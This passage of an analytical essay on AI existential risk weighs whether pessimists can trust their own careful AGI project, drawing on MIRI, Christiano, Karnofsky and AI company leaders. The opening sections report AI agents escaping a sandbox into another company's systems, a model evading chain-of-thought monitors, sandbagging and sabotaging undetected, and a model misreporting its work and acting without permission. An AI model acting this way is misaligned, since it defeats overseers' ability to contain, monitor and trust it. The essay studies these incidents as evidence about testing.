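The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that researchers later discovered the agents had built their own message board. OpenAI had not foreseen that its sandbox would fail to contain the agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxes alone, and says the company now trains its most advanced models without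 live internet access. The harm happened during testing, so a test of a superhuman system could itself be the first critical try.

OpenAI's fixes also had flaws. In September, a configuration mistake gave another OpenAI model limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and use of its most capable models, then restarted on October 1 with stronger safeguards. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report by Singh, adds that two outside organisations, the AI evaluator METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, but only after the restart.

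Anthropic became less certain about its own models for similar reasons. It had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "very low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, raised the rating to "low" because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low", even though *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model has the best scores of any so far on Anthropic's main alignment audit.

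A system can score better and still be rated worse if Anthropic now considers a good score weaker evidence than it did before. Anthropic has also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its tests, though it acknowledges that the tests still have limits. The incidents showed that earlier checks had missed something, and Anthropic adjusted its estimate in the right direction.

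OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did better on safety tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its results are harder to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on September 3, 2026, reports that Astra respects security boundaries and the limits of its tasks better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI found Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, harder to monitor. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being noticed, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

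Fewer flags can mean less misbehaviour or less detection. If Sol and Astra each misbehaved 100 times, and the monitors caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would also have half as many flags. OpenAI doesn't report that this happened. It saw the evasion mainly when it asked for it, and it found no sign of Astra hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. The improvement may well be real, but if the trend continues, builders who rely on reading a model's reasoning will have less evidence to use.

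The clearest success for testing came later that month, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

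This shows that tests can catch misalignment and that a company under commercial pressure will sometimes act on the result. It also shows that a newer model can be less aligned than the one before it, which is a problem for any plan that relies on steady improvement across generations. But it provides much less evidence about how many misaligned models would pass the tests.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the company's system card, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more evaluation awareness and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI is losing ground, because the new model was more aware of being tested and still got only similar scores. That may be right, but given Hsu and Arnesen's results, we can't safely assume that awareness always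 improves a score.

### Safety cases

A developer can put all this evidence into a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that such an argument should be clear enough to check and should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. Anthropic also thought a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was probably infeasible, and MIRI had earlier raised similar doubts about proofs.

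In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Yudkowsky doubts tests for much the same reason.

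The proposal includes some useful checks on wishful thinking. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, a different member of staff would write a dissenting report looking for flaws in the argument. Any senior leader reviewing the case could veto the training run. Developers would also track whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour, and training would stop automatically if nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time.

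To persuade a pessimist, a safety case would have to estimate how often a misaligned system would have produced the same evidence. Two outside groups plan to examine that question at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for attempts by models to undermine their own or their successors' alignment. The team will also ask whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.

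Both groups announced their projects in November 2026. The results could make it much clearer how far a pass can be trusted for today's models, and the schedules show how long checking takes. A project six months ahead of its nearest rival would use four months of that lead on one review as long as Apollo's, leaving two months to fix whatever the reviewers found.

The project must also be willing to stop if a check fails. OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and keep working on its successors, but a project that expects a rival to destroy the world within months may feel unable to wait, however bad the test results are. If it would run its system whether or not the system passes, testing doesn't improve the plan's chance of success, which stays at 5%.

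## How people with high risk estimates have answered the objection

Few prominent people, if any, seem to give default development almost no chance of going well and also say they would expect their own unverified system to work. The best-known pessimists who write about pivotal acts give their own side poor odds too. The people who run AI companies and expect their systems to turn out well mostly put the general risk far below 95%. Pessimists who think every project will probably fail, including one they would trust, disagree about what to do.

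### Accepting a gamble that nobody can offer

In item −2 of "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky says he would accept a pivotal system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He means to show how little he is asking for, not to propose running such a system. He doesn't require a proof of alignment, a perfect match with human values or certainty that nobody will die. He doesn't care what method the builders use, and he will count the problem as solved if anybody survives. He still calls it too difficult to get a significant chance of any survivors.

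Yudkowsky gives very poor odds both to default development and to a careful project using present methods, so the critics' argument does not apply to him. His position is like that of a patient who is willing to have an operation with even odds of survival but believes that no surgeon can offer odds that good.

His colleagues at MIRI were not all as pessimistic. Five answered Bensinger's 2021 survey, which asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable because AI systems didn't do what their deployers intended. Their answers were 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Bensinger warned that five replies might not represent the staff. Still, someone at 66% who wants to trust a particular project has much less to explain than someone at 98%.

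Soares's estimates have also changed. In 2014, according to a newspaper's paraphrase, he gave people a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. After a conference in Puerto Rico, he raised his estimate of humanity's chances into double digits because the spirit of cooperation impressed him and some key people seemed to understand the problem. He lowered it again when the political situation got worse and he decided that those people didn't understand the problem as well as he had thought. His pessimism therefore depended partly on how competent he thought the builders were, so he could consistently have given a better project higher odds. But he was estimating humanity's chances, not those of a system that MIRI would build.

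### Planning for a miracle

In the September 2021 chat, a participant asked Yudkowsky how he would direct other researchers if he could. He first answered that he didn't know. He saw no way out through hard work alone, and he hoped for what he called a miracle. Bensinger later explained that the word meant a surprise that contradicts Yudkowsky's picture of the world in a good direction, not an event with a negligible probability.

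Yudkowsky thought people could prepare for such a surprise without knowing what it would be. He expected that even a miracle would leave time-consuming work to do, so somebody would need to be able to run a large machine-learning project with trustworthy people and no leaks. He didn't think anyone had that ability in 2021, and he wanted to build it. He suggested, for example, that DeepMind let willing researchers form closed groups that kept their results to themselves.

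Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022 turned this into a general attitude. It measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds adds the same amount of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%. Someone who looks only at the probability may find the first change too small to be worth working for, and may be tempted to believe something more cheerful. He wanted people to have a goal they could make progress on without deceiving themselves.

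Because the post appeared on April Fool's Day, readers argued about how much of it Yudkowsky meant. Bensinger wrote, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that as far as he knew only the title and the last question and answer were jokes. Readers also wondered about a line in which doubling humanity's chances takes them "from 0% to 0%". Bensinger didn't read the zero literally. He said that if Yudkowsky had told him the chance was one in a billion, he wouldn't have believed him. One in 100,000 was also a lot lower than his own estimate, though he found it less astonishing.

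*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, recommends the same strategy under a less depressing name. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an out is a draw that could still win a losing game. Suppose a player will lose unless her next card is one of the four outs among the forty cards left in her deck. She should play as though she will draw one, because her choices make no difference if she doesn't. If asked whether she will win, she should still say she has a 10% chance.

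Several commenters noticed a weakness in the comparison. A card player can list the cards in her deck, but nobody can list the ways humanity might survive. A plan that looks like an out may not be one, and somebody who pursues it recklessly may spoil other chances they hadn't noticed. One commenter feared that a few people who wrongly believed a drastic plan was the only hope could do enough harm to outweigh the good done by many others who were inspired to do something useful. The essay rejects crazy and violent plans because they are unlikely to work, and advises people who have no real out to look for one instead of settling for the closest thing they have.

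### When a planning assumption becomes a belief

Another commenter on that essay said that people facing such bad odds go wrong by planning only for worlds in which the ideas they can think of would work, and that after doing this a couple of times they are living in a fantasy. The commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can do this about once before it becomes a bad idea.

Bensinger gave a similar warning in 2022, in the comments under Yudkowsky's list of requirements for a good project. He wrote that MIRI thought nearly everybody working full-time on alignment was relying on unrealistically optimistic assumptions. One was that alignment would carry over to new situations as well as capabilities do, and another was that the first systems able to perform a pivotal act would be safe by default. Research that depends on such an assumption is useless if the assumption is false. He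 preferred research that would probably fail but, if it succeeded, would help in the world he actually expected. He called relying on such assumptions "assuming your way out of mainline reality", and thought that freely making several of them would doom a person's research.

Each uncertain assumption that a plan depends on lowers its chance of working. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of working if a favourable assumption is true and no chance otherwise. If the assumption has a 20% chance of being true, the plan has a 16% chance of working. If the plan needs three independent assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true, its chance falls to about 0.6%.

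A planner who gives the favourable case an 80% chance, rather than 16%, has started to believe a condition they were only supposed to plan on. People can make this mistake gradually, because they spend every working day assuming the favourable case and nobody around them has a reason to mention the other one. Their behaviour gives some evidence of whether they have made it, since someone who is only planning on a condition will keep checking whether it is true and will have decided in advance what to do if it isn't.

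Some assumptions also can't serve as outs. A planner who assumes that the system will turn out to be aligned has assumed the project's success. Assuming that training will turn out to preserve a system's goals as it grows more capable is different, because people can investigate that before they run anything dangerous.

A miracle also might not help the careful project more than it helps anyone else. It raises the rescue rate only if rivals can't or won't use it too. A difficult technique that takes eighteen months to apply would raise the rate if the project had eighteen months and its rivals wouldn't wait. Yudkowsky's wish for a closed, trustworthy team makes sense on this view, because such a team could use the discovery, though he never claimed that it would produce one.

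### MIRI's turn away from building

MIRI's 2017 strategy relied on an operationally adequate project building a minimal aligned AGI, but even then MIRI did not predict that this would happen. Working backwards from a good outcome is a way to find the best route to it, but provides little evidence about whether anyone will reach it.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017, which was meant to make the route workable, had "largely failed". In 2022 Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares felt the same about their past alignment research, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to work on themselves. He added that some of the old work was still producing results and that some MIRI researchers were continuing with it. As he understood them, Yudkowsky and Soares thought the results were coming too slowly to matter before AGI arrived.

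Bensinger still considered direct work on alignment the most useful thing the world could do. He wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, so that much of the field could move to whichever had worked best. This is a sensible way to look for an unknown solution, but it would take years, and it gives no single project reason to expect that its own approach will be the one that works.

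In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that its top priority was now broad public communication and policy change, though it would keep supporting some technical research. It had become more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. A year later, MIRI (2025) attributed the change in priorities to trends in the field that increasingly suggested disaster.

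This was a considerable change from what Yudkowsky had said in the 2021 chat. When a participant asked about making the public afraid of AGI research, Yudkowsky asked what good a delay of three months or two years would do "if we all die at the end". He feared that frightened voters would hand the work to a government, or that officials would conclude that their own country had to build AGI first. If a technical miracle arrived, the same fear might make it impossible to run the project that could use it. A participant guessed that a lack of public support had slowed research on human genetic modification by more than three months. Yudkowsky thought that public hostility had blocked good uses as well as bad ones and driven the science into other countries.

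His doubts were reasonable, and a long halt addresses only some of them. A halt could last for decades, which gives the delay a purpose, but it could still fail in the ways he described. MIRI concedes this with the words "relatively speaking". An unlikely treaty can still be the best option for someone who thinks aligning a system in time is even less likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes no exception for a careful builder. Its central claim covers any group that builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, which would include a project led by Yudkowsky himself. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore accept the transfer premise in full, although critics might have expected them to resist it.

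The forecast covers only present techniques and understanding, which leaves room for an exception. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that alignment is impossible, and MIRI wants a halt long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward. After the halt, somebody might build a superhuman system with methods that nobody has today and without a rival a few months behind. A pessimist could trust that project much more without changing their present forecast, because it would lack the ignorance and haste that the critics' argument relies on.

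### Expecting ordinary development to go better

People who think the default risk is much lower have less to explain. Paul Christiano, whom Yudkowsky wouldn't rule out as the leader of an adequate project, published *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* in June 2022, soon after "AGI Ruin". He agreed that powerful AI systems had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he rejected Yudkowsky's view that people could learn little from experiments and failures before then. He expected AI systems to become very useful for alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous.

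Christiano also thought the idea of a pivotal act was misguided. He thought aligned AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as advancing research or demonstrating convincingly what an unaligned system would do, and that no single one would have to be decisive. Someone who holds this view has little use for a system that stops every rival, and doesn't need to be confident in one.

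In April 2023 Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave 46% to the wider category of humanity having somehow irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and warned that his numbers varied from day to day. If 22% were a default risk, he would need a rescue rate of only about 0.09 to give a careful project an 80% chance of success, compared with 0.79 for the deep pessimist. Any project with a slight advantage could reach 0.09. But the 80% would come almost entirely from cases in which everybody succeeds, so it would be a poor argument for letting one project act alone.

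Karnofsky is a more surprising case because in his 2012 objection he gave the Singularity Institute's hypothetical system a failure rate above 90%. In *Success without dignity*, published in March 2023, he argued that humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on the problem hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He didn't mean this as reassurance, because he thought events could go many different ways and that extra effort matters most in such situations.

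The two judgements are compatible because they concern different situations. In 2012 Karnofsky imagined people switching on a vastly superhuman AI based on an untested theory. In 2023 he was thinking mainly about systems at roughly human level, which developers could train, test and use to check one another before anyone built something much stronger. His later hope depends on this practice, so it doesn't support a project that skips it, and he has never withdrawn the reasons he gave in 2012 for distrusting such a project. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. Both his essay and Christiano's figures are more than three years old, and today's systems may have raised or lowered either man's estimate.

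Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who took part in the 2021 chat under his own name, was optimistic for a different reason. He proposed that developers deploy only systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour. Computers can check a proof with little computation, and he expected AI to become good at finding proofs. Eventually governments could require hardware that runs an AI program only after verifying its proof. He thought that valuable tasks such as designing proteins could all be done within such limits.

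Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would be. Mathematicians can prove that the arithmetic inside a neural network stays within certain error bounds, but he saw no way to get from that to a theorem about what the system is trying to do in the outside world. Omohundro replied that engineers already describe physical behaviour formally, and gave the example of a robot butler that must not leave the premises. The butler's location is easy to define, but "does not manipulate anybody" is much harder, and Omohundro admitted that he didn't yet know how to constrain a system's use of language.

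If Omohundro is right, his method would help every builder who adopted it, and compulsory hardware would make all of them adopt it. The default risk would then fall along with the risk from any one project. This optimism is coherent, but it doesn't support a plan that depends on everyone else failing.

### What the leaders of AI companies say

People who build frontier systems and also warn about catastrophe seem the most likely to hold both beliefs. In October 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Yet Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own current models as "low".

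These figures measure different things. Amodei's earlier estimate included misuse of AI by people or governments, conflict between them caused by AI, and failures of the AI itself. It also covered every developer and systems far more capable than today's. Anthropic's rating covers one kind of danger from particular existing models. An airline can consider tonight's flight very safe while expecting that some airline will have a crash in the next ten years.

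The two would conflict only if Amodei applied his general figure to misaligned superhuman systems and then made a large exception for Anthropic's. Someone who did put the default risk from such systems at 25% would need a rescue rate of only 0.2 to give their own company's system an 80% chance of being aligned. To give it a 99% chance, they would need a rescue rate of 0.96, which means the company would have to succeed in almost every case where the others fail.

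*Putting up Bumpers* does not make that claim for Anthropic. It expects developers to "muddle through" in a way that makes a good outcome likely, for two reasons. Existing training methods seem able to align early AGI systems under good conditions, and about half a dozen different checks, each built to a high standard, should catch an early system that is dangerously misaligned. The essay accepts that this approach largely gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. It also accepts that aligning even a human-level model might turn out to be enormously slow and expensive, in which case the plan works only if competitors and regulators leave developers enough time.

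So the essay's hope comes from the view that alignment is of intermediate difficulty, and it covers only systems up to about the level of human experts. The essay does not extend its confidence about early AGI to a pivotal system.

Elon Musk came closer to making an exception for his own system. In April 2023, when he was planning the company that became xAI, he said he would build an AI that sought the truth and tried to understand the universe. He thought this might be the best path to safety, because such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humans, who are an interesting part of the universe. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%.

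Musk at least names a difference in the superhuman system itself, but his argument needs two further steps. Training has to produce an AI that really wants to understand the universe, when many other goals would lead to the same behaviour in training. And an AI with that goal has to find living, free people more interesting than whatever else it could make out of the same resources. Even then, its interest might not protect people, since biologists find mice interesting and still sometimes harm them in experiments. But Musk gave no probability for his own system, and his general estimate is far from the deep pessimist's 95%. When xAI introduced Grok 4 in July 2025, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. He was expressing hope and didn't claim to have solved the problem.

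In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei made no exception for his own company, Anthropic. He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The evaluators would examine Anthropic's models as well as everyone else's, and a slower pace would give its researchers more time. Both proposals make more sense for someone who thinks his company needs checking and time than for someone who thinks it can safely win a race.
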